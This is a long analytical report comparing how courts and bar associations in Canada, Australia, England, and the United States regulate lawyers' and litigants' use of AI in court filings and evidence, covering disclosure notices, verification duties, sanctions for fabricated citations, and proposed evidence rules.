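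The remaining explanation is that many users believe the rule doesn't cover them, and some are right. A lawyer who asks AI to criticise a draft, or who rewrites its ideas in her own words, can reasonably rely on the exemption for suggestions. A year after the revision, Chelsea Nimmo, who represented intellectual property lawyers on the committee of judges and lawyers, was still asking when a declaration was required. According to the minutes, one is needed when AI drafts paragraphs about evidence or case law, which is narrower than Diner's advice about finding cases. They also record that changes in how people use AI keep blurring the boundaries. The careful definition therefore makes the compliance figure harder to interpret, because a document without a declaration may or may not comply with the rule.

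The figure also doesn't measure how many people broke the rule, since nobody knows how many documents contained AI text. Researchers have estimated this for US complaints by running text detectors over them, but the Federal Court has published nothing similar. The count doesn't separate lawyers from self-represented litigants, or show whether undeclared filings contained more errors than declared ones. It may also miss some declarations, because they are in the first paragraph of a document, not in a searchable field, and in May 2025 the court's registry had a backlog of more than 7,000 documents, few staff and outdated systems.

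### Hussein and the cases after it

In 2025 the court began to penalise people who didn't declare their AI use. The Hussein family was challenging an immigration decision, and the court could not find several of the cases their lawyer cited. Associate Judge Catharine Moore issued four directions before the lawyer admitted using Visto.ai, a research tool built for Canadian immigration lawyers (Reingold and Burns 2025, *AI in Canada*). It had invented two cases and misdescribed a real one. Moore called generative AI "a perfectly valid tool", but found that the lawyer's delay amounted to an attempt to mislead the court. She added that she might have been more sympathetic had he explained himself earlier (quoted in McCarthy Tétrault, *Verify and Disclose*).

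Visto.ai shows why Diner's exclusion of legal research software is risky. A lawyer could honestly regard Visto.ai as research software, yet it generated the content that caused the problem. The lawyer in this case didn't argue that it was research software.

On June 24, 2025, in *Hussein v. Minister of Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship*, Moore ordered the family's lawyer to pay $100 personally. She wrote that the real issue was not his use of AI but "the failure to declare that use", and noted that even his apology didn't mention the court's notice. She kept the sum small partly because he had not charged the family for the work, and partly because of the conduct of the government, which would receive the money. The government's lawyers had not responded to any of the court's four directions, and Moore wrote that if they had noticed the fake cases, they should have told the court.

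That silence matters because Diner hoped that opposing lawyers would do most of the checking once a declaration alerted them. In *Hussein*, the government's lawyers received a brief citing two cases that didn't exist, and either didn't look them up or didn't tell the court. A declaration might have changed that, but the court caught the problem itself by looking for the cases.

Four days before the $100 order, the court had amended its general practice guidelines to state the consequences of ignoring the notice. According to Reingold and Burns, these may include an adverse costs award or an order to show cause why a party or lawyer should not be held in contempt. In October Crampton told Schmitz that the $100 order was "a signal" and that the court "won't hesitate" to award larger sums or begin contempt proceedings, because it could not have people "thumbing their noses at our practice directions".

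In July 2025, the Federal Court decided *Lloyd's Register Canada Ltd. v. Choi*. Choi, who had no lawyer, had cited a nonexistent 2004 decision in his motion record. He admitted using AI for drafting and preliminary research but said the citation was his own mistake. Justice Simon Fothergill did not believe him. A labour tribunal had already found more than 30 misrepresented authorities in Choi's earlier submissions and had made him aware of the court's notice. Fothergill removed the record from the file and ordered Choi to pay $500.

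In *Arora v. Canadian National Railway*, summarised in Canadian Lawyer, Associate Judge Kathleen Ring inferred from two nonexistent cases that Amit Arora, another self-represented litigant, had used AI without declaring it. She ordered him to pay the railway $1,000 in costs for a motion he had lost on other grounds. She also warned him that he could face sanctions if he used generative AI in his next filing, due in February 2026, without declaring it and verifying the output. Choi and Arora both owed more than the Husseins' lawyer, which fits poorly with a notice meant to treat everyone alike. However, Choi was a repeat offender and Arora's payment was not a fine.

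In all three disputes, the undeclared AI use came to light because of fake cases. A litigant who files accurate AI-written text without a declaration would not be caught this way, so in practice the penalties fall on people who didn't check their citations. A rule that required only checking would have caught the same people. Ontario adopted such a rule for factums (written arguments), requiring lawyers to certify that every authority cited is authentic. Moore noted this difference between the Federal Court's rule and Ontario's when she distinguished *Ko v. Li*, an Ontario case in which a lawyer had also cited fake authorities.

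### The notice in 2026

The court has kept the May 2024 wording. Its *Interim Principles and Guidelines on the Court's Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which govern its own staff and judges, still refer litigants to that notice and to the video. *Canadian Lawyer survey* (Mach, 2026) lists no later notice for litigants, though the Federal Court didn't take part in it. The court's latest public count is still the four or five declarations reported in May 2025.

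Other Canadian courts have mostly chosen lighter rules. By Mach's count, 21 had published guidelines for lawyers and litigants by June 2026. Manitoba's Court of King's Bench has kept its 2023 disclosure rule, but a January 2026 direction from Saskatchewan's Court of King's Bench simply makes whoever files a document responsible for its accuracy. The Provincial Court of British Columbia requires people to disclose the extent of their AI use only when a judge asks.

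*GenAI is changing how self-represented parties engage with Canada's courts* (Mach, 2026) reports that there is still too little data to measure how many Canadians draft court documents with AI, but that people without lawyers account for the vast majority of known cases involving AI-invented material. Court decisions can contain citation errors too. An audit found dozens of inaccurate citations in Federal Court decisions, which led the court's chief justice to promise a review of its decisions (Mach, 2026, *Organization's audit of Federal Court decisions finds dozens of inaccurate citations*).

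The newest wording comes from the Immigration and Refugee Board of Canada, a tribunal whose decisions the Federal Court reviews. Its *Practice notice* (2026), in force since September 7, covers content "created or materially changed by AI". The words "materially changed" directly address the case of a lawyer who has a chatbot cut her draft in half, though she must still judge whether the change is material.

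## Rules that separate evidence from argument

The Federal Court of Canada leaves expert reports out of its declaration rule because experts already have to explain their methods. Courts and rule-makers in Australia, North Carolina and England have gone further by basing their rules mainly on a document's purpose. They regulate AI more strictly in evidence, which a party offers to prove a fact, than in argument.

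These rules separate evidence from argument because errors in evidence can be much harder to find. Anyone with a legal database can look up a case cited in a brief. But suppose a witness tells a solicitor that a van was "going a bit quick", and a chatbot changes this to "the van was travelling well above the speed limit". No database records what the witness said. Unless somebody kept a note or recording of the interview, the only check is the witness's memory, which reading the polished statement may have changed.

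### New South Wales

The Supreme Court of New South Wales, the Australian state's highest court, issued Practice Note SC Gen 23 in November 2024. It replaced the text on January 28, 2025, before the note took effect on February 3, and the published amendment history lists no other change. The District Court of New South Wales' *Generative AI Practice Note* (2024) adopts the Supreme Court's note "as it may from time to time be amended", and the Local Court of New South Wales' *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) did the same from January 12, 2026. Lawyers therefore face the same text in all three courts, which is rare among American districts.

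The note defines generative AI as AI "capable of creating new content", including text, images or sounds, from patterns in its training material. It gives 14 products as examples, among them the outdated name Google Bard. The exclusions are more useful:

- software that merely corrects spelling or grammar, transcribes, translates or helps with formatting, and doesn't otherwise generate substantive content
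- search engines that list websites without producing "an apparently personalised textual answer"
- legal research software that uses AI to search legislation, judgments and legal writing

The rule therefore covers Google's AI summary but not the list of results below it. The note also names Westlaw Precision as an example of generative AI but excludes AI-assisted searches of case law. A lawyer who reads it carefully can tell that the rule applies by feature rather than by brand, whereas the North Carolina federal order exempted brands.

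The note permits AI in argument, where lawyers and self-represented litigants may use it to prepare written submissions and chronologies or to summarise documents. If they use it for submissions, they must verify in the submissions themselves that every authority exists, is accurate and is relevant, and do the same for references to the evidence. They can't do this checking solely with another generative AI tool.

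The note mostly forbids AI in evidence. Nobody may use it to generate the content of an affidavit (a sworn written statement), a witness statement or a character reference, or for "altering, embellishing, strengthening or diluting or otherwise rephrasing" what a witness has written. Each of these documents must state that generative AI did not generate its content. Lawyers may use AI for preparatory work, presumably including drafting interview questions. In exceptional cases, the court may allow the use of AI to prepare an attachment to the statement.

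Experts need the court's permission before they use generative AI to draft any part of a report. The application must name the program and its version, explain the benefit of using it and list the documents the expert proposes to enter. An expert who gets permission must mark the parts prepared with AI and normally attach a record of the prompts and settings. In professional negligence claims, where the rules call for an expert report at the outset, the party instead asks at the first directions hearing for permission to rely on the report.

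The ban on rephrasing is hard to apply because the definition excludes grammar checkers, yet correcting a witness's grammar can change the meaning. The note also does not stop a solicitor from making the same changes by hand. The ban is harder on self-represented litigants who write poor English, because they cannot use a chatbot to turn a muddled account into a readable affidavit.

### Disclosure in Cabarrus County

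Judge Martin McGee, of a state trial court in Cabarrus County, North Carolina, requires disclosure where New South Wales imposes a ban. He revised his July 2024 order in December 2025. According to RAILS (2026), a newsletter from a Duke University programme on responsible AI in legal services, the revised order requires disclosure when AI is used to create, alter or analyse evidence, but not when it is used for drafting, research or other support for advocacy. Under existing professional rules, lawyers and litigants remain responsible for everything they file.

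The party must generally disclose 90 days before trial. The order's reason, according to Denning in *Artificial Intelligence, Local Orders, and the Courts*, is that a problem discovered mid-trial may leave the other side without a fair chance to respond and the judge without time to rule properly. If a party has used AI to sharpen security footage, for instance, the opponent needs time to obtain the original and perhaps hire an expert to identify the details the software added. A statement at the top of a brief filed the week before trial would come too late.

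McGee also included a chart showing which common situations require disclosure, so his examples are easier to find than the Federal Court of Canada's.

The word "analyses" in the summary is hard to interpret. Denning describes a narrower duty, covering AI that generates or alters evidence. A lawyer who asks a chatbot to find contradictions between two witnesses' testimony is analysing evidence, but is also preparing an argument. If that triggered disclosure, the lawyer would have to reveal trial strategy three months early. The sensible reading is that a party must disclose the analysis only if it will offer the result as proof, as with software that matches a face in the footage to the defendant's. McGee is now developing a model order that other courts could adapt, so the meaning of the word may matter well beyond one county.

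### The Civil Justice Council's proposals

A working group of the Civil Justice Council, which advises on the civil courts in England and Wales, published the interim report *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* in February 2026. The group, chaired by the judge Sir Colin Birss, proposed that lawyers should not have to declare AI use in statements of case, which set out each side's claims, or in skeleton arguments, which outline its legal submissions. Instead, a named legal representative would have to take professional responsibility for the document. The group expected that it would soon be difficult to tell when lawyers had used AI, and feared that declarations would raise more questions for the court and cause delay.

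The group's proposal for witness statements at trial was much stricter. A lawyer who helped prepare a statement would declare that AI had not generated its content, including by altering or rephrasing the evidence. The wording closely follows the New South Wales note, but English courts already had rules against lawyers reshaping evidence. A statement should be in the witness's own words if practicable, and in the Business and Property Courts, which hear commercial disputes, a lawyer who drafts a trial statement must not go beyond the record of what the witness said. The declaration would extend that principle to software, so it is less open to the objection that lawyers have always polished statements. The group also recognized that statements prepared with AI could still mislead unless lawyers must keep notes or recordings of the interview, which is the proposal's main weakness.

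The final report, published in October 2026, kept the division between evidence and argument but changed the wording. *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use"* (Legal Futures, 2026) reports that a witness of fact would declare that no AI tool had "generated or influenced" the statement's "substantive content". The group stressed that it cared about the result of using AI, not the use itself or the tool. *Report addresses AI use to prepare documents in UK civil proceedings* (Carolino, 2026) adds that the declaration would not prevent the use of any particular tool.

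"Influenced" makes the new wording broader, since it could cover a witness who asks a chatbot how such accidents usually happen and then writes the statement unaided. "Substantive" may make it narrower by allowing a tool to smooth a clumsy sentence, which would have counted as rephrasing under the February wording. As Carolino describes the proposal, the witness makes the declaration, whereas under the interim report the lawyer would have made it. Witnesses know what they typed into a chatbot, but they may not know what software their solicitor used on the draft.

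Under the Council's final proposals, experts would declare when AI had generated or influenced the substance of a report, in enough detail for the other side to test it. They would not need permission in advance, as they do in New South Wales. Disclosure suits experts better than a ban, since AI may be the proper way to analyse a large set of data. The interim report cited a 2025 survey by the training company Bond Solon, in which 20% of 525 respondents had used AI in their work as expert witnesses. It also cited *Kohls v. Ellison*, a Minnesota case in which an expert drafted a report with AI and accidentally submitted false information.

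These remain recommendations. The report proposes that the Civil Procedure Rule Committee write a practice direction, and calls for urgent work on self-represented litigants, whom the group's remit excluded. Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council calls for new practice direction on AI use* reports that the group made 15 recommendations and rejected a general duty on lawyers to identify their AI tools. Some judges may not wait for a practice direction. In November, *UK judge instructs expert witnesses to be transparent about AI use* (So, 2026) reported an instruction in line with the Council's proposal.

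### Proposed Rule 707

US rule-makers have worked on the related problem of parties offering AI output itself as proof. Federal Rule of Evidence 702 lets an expert testify only if the testimony will help the judge or jury, rests on sufficient facts and applies reliable methods reliably. A party might avoid that test by having an employee who only ran the program, rather than an expert, present a face-recognition match. The other side can't cross-examine the program.

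In May 2025 the federal judiciary's Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules proposed a new Rule 707. The draft, which Bexis (2025) reproduced on the Drug and Device Law blog, would apply Rule 702's standards to "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert, if Rule 702 would cover the same evidence from a human witness. The version published for comment that August exempted the output of simple scientific instruments.

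Both phrases drew objections. In its comment, the Washington Legal Foundation (WLF, 2026) asked what a "machine" was and observed that a computer printout is literally machine-generated evidence. Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the American Association for Justice also called the rule too broad. Other commenters found the exception for simple instruments vague. "Simple" could refer to how a device works or how easily someone can read it. A mercury thermometer is simple in both respects, but a breath tester is simple only to read, since the single number it displays depends on sensors and software. Simplicity is also a poor guide to reliability, because a simple device can be badly calibrated.

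The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) received 59 written comments by the deadline. Only three supported the rule without reservation, while 27 wanted revisions and 27 opposed it. At its meeting on May 7, the committee preferred a redraft that makes several changes:

| Issue | Published draft | May 2026 redraft |
|---|---|---|
| What the rule covers | "Machine-generated evidence" | "A product of artificial intelligence" |
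| Exemption | Simple scientific instruments | Facts a judge may accept without proof, such as a distance on Google Maps |
| Expert to explain the system | Not expressly required | Ordinarily required, except in exceptional circumstances |
| Warning to the other side | Mentioned only in the accompanying note | Required by the rule |

The new exemption is better because it depends on whether anyone could reasonably dispute the result, not on how complicated the device is. Elizabeth Shapiro of the Justice Department told the committee that judges' decisions on this would be too subjective to exempt accepted technologies reliably. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, expected that after a transition period courts would agree on which technologies qualified.

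The redraft takes its definition of AI from a 2020 federal statute. The definition covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by humans. It doesn't mention learning from data, so a fixed formula in a spreadsheet might qualify. The rule is limited more by a second condition, that the output would count as expert testimony if it came from a person. Nicole Owens, a federal public defender, gave the example of Cellebrite, a tool for extracting data from phones. A straight copy of a phone may need no expert, but an AI program that infers from the same data who is connected is doing an expert's work. Drawing that distinction doesn't require a precise definition of AI.

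The committee also has a working draft on deepfakes, Rule 901(c). If an opponent presented enough evidence that generative AI fabricated an item, the party offering it would have to prove that it is more likely than not authentic. One member said he couldn't tell what the draft's definition of generative AI covered. The chair, Judge Jesse Furman, asked whether the rule should cover all alleged fakes, which would remove the need for a definition. Daniel Capra, who drafts for the committee, worried that this would unsettle the law on other evidence, such as social media posts. Deepfake challenges are still rare in federal courts. Of 931 federal judges who answered a survey, 15 had encountered one.

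Neither rule is close to taking effect. The committee scheduled both for discussion with technical experts and litigators at its autumn meeting, which Govly (2026) lists for October 15 in Boston. The revised Rule 707 would still need another round of public comment. Furman noted that a rule published in summer 2026 would not have taken effect until December 2028. On the same timetable, a rule published in 2027 would take effect in December 2029. The Justice Department would prefer no Rule 707.

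### A translation and a summary attached to a brief

Evidence and argument are hardest to separate when one document serves as both. Suppose a lawyer in a dispute over a broken factory machine attaches two AI-generated documents to a brief: an English translation of the supplier's German emails and a five-page summary of 3,000 pages of maintenance records. Both support the lawyer's argument, but the judge will also rely on them to learn what happened.

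The New South Wales note excludes software that merely translates, so it probably doesn't cover the translation unless the lawyer also asked a chatbot to improve the emails' wording. McGee's order probably requires disclosure if the lawyer will use the translation as proof, because AI created the English text. The Civil Justice Council's proposed declarations concern witness statements and expert reports, not ordinary exhibits. The Council's interim report suggested allowing public machine translation of foreign-language witness statements if the party named the tool and the other side could use it to check the result. Rule 707, as redrafted, would matter only if the lawyer offered the translation at trial, where it might well apply because translating is a skilled task. Canada's Justice Diner would usually treat the translation as AI co-authorship.

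One weakness of classifying documents by purpose is that the same text can fall under different rules. In New South Wales, a lawyer may use AI to summarise records and include the summary in written submissions after checking it against the records. But the practice note also bans generative AI in material "tendered in evidence", so the same summary may be forbidden as an exhibit. A lawyer could avoid the stricter rule by moving the summary into the brief, although the judge would read the same words. If the records came from a subpoena, the note also bars the lawyer from entering them into an AI program unless the data will stay confidential, be used only for that case and not be used to train any model.

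It would help to ask whether the other side can compare the AI's output with an original. A German speaker can check the translation against the emails. The opponent can check a maintenance entry that the summary quotes, but may have to read all 3,000 pages to discover that the summary left out a missed inspection. A witness statement has no original unless someone recorded the interview. The risk therefore depends on what the party has kept and how much work a check would take, as well as on whether the document counts as evidence.

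A duty to preserve the source and a record of what the AI did would address the risk of AI reshaping a witness's memory more directly than a declaration. New South Wales already requires something similar from experts who use AI. For other witnesses, it relies on a statement that AI was not used, which is very hard to disprove because a reshaped memory contains no invented case citation to expose it. Recording interviews would reveal changes made by lawyers as well as by software, but lawyers would resist giving opponents recordings of conversations they can often keep confidential.

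## Verification without disclosure: state courts and bar ethics opinions

New York's state courts also treat evidence separately from argument, but their policy is to allow AI in preparing papers without requiring disclosure on filing. That policy is in Part 161 of their rules, in force since June 1, 2026. Connecticut's state judges adopted a verification duty the same month. Since 2023, bar associations have mostly taken the same approach, applying lawyers' existing duties to new tools.

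Rules that require verification but not disclosure can define AI less precisely, because a lawyer who is unsure whether a tool counts as AI must still check the filing. But these rules depend on lawyers knowing how much checking a tool needs, and there is little evidence on that.

### New York's Part 161

In November 2025, Greenberg Traurig found no statewide rule in New York on disclosing AI use, only the orders of individual judges. Chief Administrative Judge Joseph Zayas had already set up an advisory committee, which now has more than 40 judges, lawyers, academics and officials. The committee feared that New York courts would issue conflicting orders, as federal courts had. The New York State Unified Court System's *Annual Report to the Chief Judge and Chief Administrative Judge* (2025) cites the 2023 critique by Grossman, Grimm and Brown and calls such concerns well founded. The committee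 also opposed a separate AI rule for the Commercial Division, mainly because it wanted any rule to apply in every court.

The committee rejected a ban on AI because people can use it without knowing, since developers keep building it into everyday software, and because a ban would rule out many valuable uses. It also argued against requiring disclosure, saying that once a lawyer has reviewed a paper properly, the court has no reason to ask how the lawyer drafted it. Bloomberg Law's *NY Court System Proposes Permissive AI Policy for Attorneys* (2026) quotes the committee's view that the best protection is a certification "implicit in the act of signing the paper".

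This argument assumes that the review took place, which a judge can't see. Fuentes wanted disclosure to help him confirm that legal research was accurate. But the Federal Court of Canada received three or four declarations in a year, so New York probably gave up very little information by not requiring disclosure.

The New York State Unified Court System's *Administrative Order of the Chief Administrative Judge of the Courts* (2026) sets out a policy and a model rule that judges may adopt. Under the model rule, anyone who uses an AI tool to prepare a paper must review the paper carefully and check independently that nothing in it is invented. The signer certifies this review by signing the paper and does not attach a separate certificate.

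The committee's draft covered only generative AI. The final version covers all AI and takes its definition from the same federal statute as the redraft of Rule 707. That definition plausibly includes the software that ranks results in Westlaw. In a disclosure rule, that breadth would recreate the problem with Baylson's order. In New York it adds little burden, because a lawyer who has only searched Westlaw must check for invented cases, and the lawyer's signature already implied that check.

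The broad definition does cause a problem in one sentence of the model rule, under which everyone who uses an AI tool is expected to understand "that tool's capabilities and limitations". Read literally, this includes the ranking software. The penalty clause appears to apply only to the duty of review, so a judge is unlikely to punish a lawyer for not knowing how Westlaw sorts cases.

The duty applies to the whole paper, so a lawyer who used a chatbot for one section can't limit the review to that section. It also covers papers that a party serves on an opponent without filing them. But the model rule only requires the reviewer to look for fabricated material, so a lawyer can comply while citing a real case that doesn't support the argument, an error that the Tenth Circuit's certificate covers. New York's older sanctions rule prohibits frivolous legal arguments and false statements of material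 fact, which would cover a gross misdescription but not an honest misreading.

The order also doesn't clearly separate argument from evidence. It defines a "paper" to include affidavits, then excludes materials "constituting or proffered as evidence". An affidavit filed with a motion is often the evidence for that motion. If it counts as a paper, a witness may use a chatbot to write it and need only check for fabrications. If it counts as evidence, Part 161 doesn't apply, and the order leaves it to unspecified "separate considerations and requirements". New South Wales avoids this ambiguity by naming affidavits in its ban.

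### How far the policy binds judges

Judges don't have to adopt the model rule. The committee wanted to respect their authority over their own courtrooms, so the order states that courts "should not" require disclosure and encourages them to use the standard text. The order doesn't expressly cancel earlier rules such as Justice Bannon's, which requires a certificate even from people who used no AI, so a lawyer who appears before a judge with such a rule would be unwise to ignore it. The supporting memorandum also limits the policy against requiring disclosure to the time of filing, so a judge who later finds a fake case can still ask how it got into the filing.

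The legislature could overturn the policy. Legal AI Governance's *New York*, an unofficial tracker, lists a pending bill, S2698, that would require AI disclosure in civil filings.

A policy that relies on existing duties works only for people who know about them. The committee accepted this in its work on access to the courts, reasoning that lawyers need only a reminder, whereas people without lawyers may not know the rules of procedure and aren't bound by the lawyers' conduct rules. Its subcommittee proposed adding advice on AI to the information these litigants receive when a case starts and posting videos on the court system's help page. Yet the model rule requires the same of them as of lawyers, and its warning about fabricated citations reaches only those who read the judge's rules. Williams, who works at a New York appellate court, objects in *From Process to Evidence* (2026) that the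 burden falls on the parties least able to carry it. The committee found that judges have let litigants without lawyers off with a warning in most cases, which softens the rule but makes the outcome depend on the judge.

Courts can enforce verification duties without proof that anyone used AI. The Bad Faith newsletter's *What New York actually decided about AI in legal practice* describes sanctions that appellate courts imposed for fictitious cases before Part 161, including $7,500 in *LeTennier*. Those sanctions show that the old rules were usable but hadn't prevented the filings. The New York State Bar Association's *AI and the Courts*, an August 2026 article by Judge Gerald Lebovits, notes that questions remain about how courts will enforce the existing duties.

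### The October guide and Connecticut's rule

On October 26, 2026, New York's committee published a guide for lawyers on the risks of preparing court papers with AI. Lawyers who use AI must understand how it works and independently verify every fact, quotation and claim it supplies, according to the Taiwanese news report *紐約州法院祭AI指引 律師提交文件須防「幻覺」* (何, 2026). The guide recommends checking AI output against databases such as Westlaw and LexisNexis, looking for hidden bias or inappropriate wording, and keeping a written record of the checks. Lawyers still don't have to disclose their AI use, as The Professions Cloud's *New York Courts' AI Guide for Attorneys* (2026) also notes.

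The written record is the most useful addition. A lawyer can sign without checking anything, but it is hard to list when and where she read each case without doing the work. A record would also have helped the lawyer in *Smith v. Polk Co.*, who had to explain afterwards what she had and hadn't checked. It stays in the lawyer's files, so it adds no work for the court until a problem appears. A lawyer could invent a record afterwards, but that would be deception, which judges since *Mata* have punished more severely than carelessness.

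Connecticut's judges wrote a stricter rule. Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings* reports that lawyers and self-represented litigants must independently verify all citations, legal authorities and evidence that generative AI produces, and that a breach can bring sanctions that end the case. Unlike New York's rule, Connecticut's applies only to generative AI, covers evidence and warns of case-ending sanctions.

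Including evidence closes a gap but makes verification harder. A lawyer can check a citation by reading the case, but an AI translation or a summary of thousands of records takes far more work to check. Connecticut's duty also depends on where the material came from, so a lawyer who copies from a colleague's memo, as in the Institute for Justice's example, could breach it without knowing.

### ABA Formal Opinion 512

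Bar associations arrived at verification without disclosure before the New York courts did. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 covers lawyers' existing duties on competence, confidentiality, communication, candour, supervision and fees, and creates no new rule.

To be competent, lawyers must have a reasonable understanding of the "capabilities and limitations" of any tool they use, but they may "draw on the expertise of others" to gain it. New York's model rule also uses the phrase "capabilities and limitations".

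The opinion's most distinctive position is that the right amount of verification "will necessarily depend on the GAI [generative AI] tool and the specific task", as quoted by Williams. A lawyer may check less if earlier experience or testing gives a "reasonable basis for relying on its results".

Suppose a lawyer has a tool summarise 50 short leases and checks every summary against its lease. If all 50 are accurate, the lawyer has some reason to check only a sample of the next 50. The opinion's approach makes sense for this kind of work, since there would be no reason to use the tool if the lawyer had to read every lease in full anyway. It would be dangerous for citations in a brief, because one fake case in a hundred can bring a sanction and looking up a case takes minutes. Under Part 161, the duty to ensure that a paper contains no fabrications stays the same however reliable the tool has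 been.

The two approaches are compatible if a lawyer treats them as meeting different needs. A court needs the filed paper to be accurate, however the lawyer produced it. A client who pays by the hour also needs the lawyer not to redo work that a reliable tool has done well.

### What bar associations tell lawyers

State and city bars have issued their own guidance, some of it before Opinion 512. The table covers a selection, including guidance issued or revised in 2025 and 2026.

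| Guidance | What it covers | What it asks of lawyers |
|---|---|---|
| State Bar of Michigan, Opinion JI-155, October 2023 | Advancing technology, including AI; mainly for judges | Keep up competence as technology changes |
| California practical guidance, 2023 version | Generative AI | Tell clients about AI use |
| California practical guidance, 2026 version | Adds AI agents | Apply existing duties to systems that act with more autonomy |
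| Florida Bar, 2024 | AI tools used on a client's case | Obtain the client's informed consent first |
| New York State Bar task force, April 2024 | AI tools used on a client's case | Tell the client; supervise staff who use AI |
| New York City Bar, Opinion 2024-5, August 2024 | Generative AI | Supplement AI research with human research |
| Mississippi Bar, Opinion 267, November 2024 | AI tools | Protect confidences, bill for time actually spent, consider disclosure to the client |
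| New York City Bar, Opinion 2025-6 | AI recording and transcription of conversations | Obtain the client's consent first |
| New York State Bar guidelines, October 2026 | AI generally, with separate guidance on agents | Follow 20 guidelines on matters from competence to advertising |

The Michigan and Mississippi entries come from Internet For Lawyers' list of ethics opinions. City News Miami's *Florida leads ethical AI adoption* compares the 2024 advice in Florida, California and New York, of which Florida's was the strictest.

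Several bars therefore want lawyers to tell clients when they use AI, while the New York courts don't want lawyers to tell judges. These positions are compatible because the client owns the confidential information that a lawyer might type into a tool, pays for the work, and can refuse the use of AI if told in advance. A judge reading a finished brief has no similar choice to make and can check the citations directly.

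But a duty to tell the client raises the definition problem again. The New York State Bar Association described its 2024 report as advising lawyers to tell clients when they use "AI tools" in their cases. Taken literally, this would cover a Westlaw search, and a client who received such a notice in every case would learn as little as a judge reading the disclosures under Baylson's order. The definition matters even more under Florida's request for consent, because the lawyer would have to wait for an answer before using the tool.

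The New York State Bar Association's *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers' Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) move some way towards solving this. The association's governing House of Delegates approved them on October 31, 2026. Their 15-term glossary defines AI, AI tools and generative AI, but also "material use" and "consequential use", which classify what a lawyer does with a tool rather than the tool itself. A duty that depends on the importance of the use can leave out the Westlaw search without a list of exempt brands. Lawyers would still disagree about what is material, as litigants before Canada's Immigration and Refugee Board may, but they already make that kind of judgement when deciding what to tell clients.

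The guidelines also cover agents, which can act as well as produce text, for example by sending an email or filing a form. Checking before signing doesn't work if the agent has already sent the email. The state bar covers agents under supervision, alongside junior lawyers, outside vendors and non-lawyer staff. A lawyer would then be responsible for an agent much as for a paralegal, and would have to decide in advance what it may do alone. The analogy helps, but a lawyer can question a paralegal and knows roughly what mistakes people make. According to Williams, the committee itself doubted whether lawyers could supervise what they don't understand.

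California is updating the existing framework in a similar way. Daily Journal's *New guidance proposed rule changes on generative AI in legal practice* reports that the state bar's new practical guidance replaces the 2023 version and addresses the "unique challenges" of agents. The bar also proposed changes to the official comments on its conduct rules, leaving the rules themselves untouched. The public comment period closed on May 4, 2026. The proposals are more specific than earlier warnings about what firms must do when they adopt autonomous systems. Comments are easier to change than rules but carry less authority. Law360's *NYC Bar Committee Calls For Nationwide AI Rules Framework* reports that in August 2026 a New York City Bar committee called for something firmer, a national framework within the Model Rules themselves.

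Fees are the clearest example of this method, because an existing rule gives a definite answer. Lawyers who charge by the hour may charge only for hours worked, so if AI turns a ten-hour task into a two-hour task, the lawyer bills two hours. Mississippi's opinion takes this position, and Law360's *NY State Bar Says Attys Can't Bill Time Saved By AI* reports that New York's state bar has told lawyers not to bill for time saved or for time spent learning a new tool. Applying this rule doesn't require a definition of AI. Time spent checking the output counts as work, so the client's saving depends on how much checking the lawyer does.

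### Consumer tools and confidential tools

Confidentiality is the one duty that requires lawyers to distinguish between AI tools. They must know whether a provider keeps what they type, lets its staff read it or trains a model on it. Two recent court decisions show that these practices may also affect whether an opponent can obtain the conversation.

i24NEWS's *Courtroom 'hallucinations'* (2026) reports that a federal court in New York ruled that conversations with chatbots are not privileged. Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer for the purpose of legal advice. A person who asks a chatbot about a case is not talking to a lawyer, and may be using a service whose terms allow the company to keep the text. On the other side, Williams cites a New York court that gave a litigant's prompts conditional protection as trial preparation material.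 That protection covers what a party prepares for litigation. It doesn't require a lawyer on the other end of the conversation, though a court can order disclosure if the opponent shows enough need.

The decisions don't have to conflict, because they concern different protections, attorney-client privilege and the protection for trial preparation. Together they suggest that the line between consumer and confidential tools matters, but less than it first appears. A closed system with strict terms helps keep a conversation confidential, but a client who uses one alone may still have no privilege, because the software isn't a lawyer. Protection for trial preparation is more valuable than privilege to people without lawyers, who have no lawyer to speak with in confidence.

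New York's courts already draw such a line for their own staff. Ropes & Gray's *New York* quotes their interim policy, which forbids staff to upload confidential information to "any generative AI program that does not operate on a private model". The annual report illustrates the difference with two products on the first approved list. Microsoft's Copilot Chat doesn't learn from what users enter, whereas the approved version of ChatGPT ran on an open training model, so only Copilot Chat was suitable for confidential material.

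This test is better than a list of brands because it depends on how the provider handles data, but it is harder for an outsider to apply. One company may sell consumer and business accounts that have the same name and look much the same on screen but have different terms. A litigant is unlikely to know which terms apply, and a lawyer can find out only by reading the contract and checking the settings.

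The rulings also complicate the advice to keep records. New York's guide recommends a written record of verification, and Judge Kang advised lawyers to keep their prompts. If an opponent can obtain those records, a careful lawyer may have to hand over material that includes the weak points they asked a chatbot to find, while a lawyer who kept no records has nothing to hand over. Protection for trial preparation reduces this problem, but it is conditional, so lawyers can't be certain it will hold. A log of which cases the lawyer read, kept apart from the prompts, would show that the lawyer checked them and reveal much less strategy.

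### Duties that need evidence

Williams raises the most serious objection to this approach. A lawyer who must understand a tool's limits and check its work in proportion to them needs to know how often it fails at the task, how serious the failures are, and how likely a reviewer is to notice them. Existing studies mostly measure how often particular tools fail at a single point in time. They don't grade the seriousness of the errors or measure how often people catch them.

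The available error rates are high but old. In one study that Williams cites, general-purpose models answered 58% to 82% of questions about case law incorrectly. In another, commercial legal research tools gave incorrect or unsupported answers 17% to 33% of the time. The state bar cited the first study in 2024 and Opinion 512 cited the second, so both studies tested tools that are now more than two years old. A lawyer can't use these figures to judge how far to trust a product bought in December 2026. The state bar has acknowledged that independent studies and benchmarks are not available, yet it tells lawyers to vet tools for reliability and accuracy.

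Opinion 512 allows for lawyers testing tools themselves, but this is a weak substitute. A tool that summarised short documents well may do worse when it drafts an argument from hundreds of long ones, and a tool adjusted for one state's law may mislead a lawyer in another. Providers also change their models, sometimes without changing the name, so a firm's private test goes out of date. Other firms never see that test. Larger firms can at least afford to run one, but New York's guidance on access to justice tells legal aid organisations to track their own error rates, although they have the least money and staff to do it.

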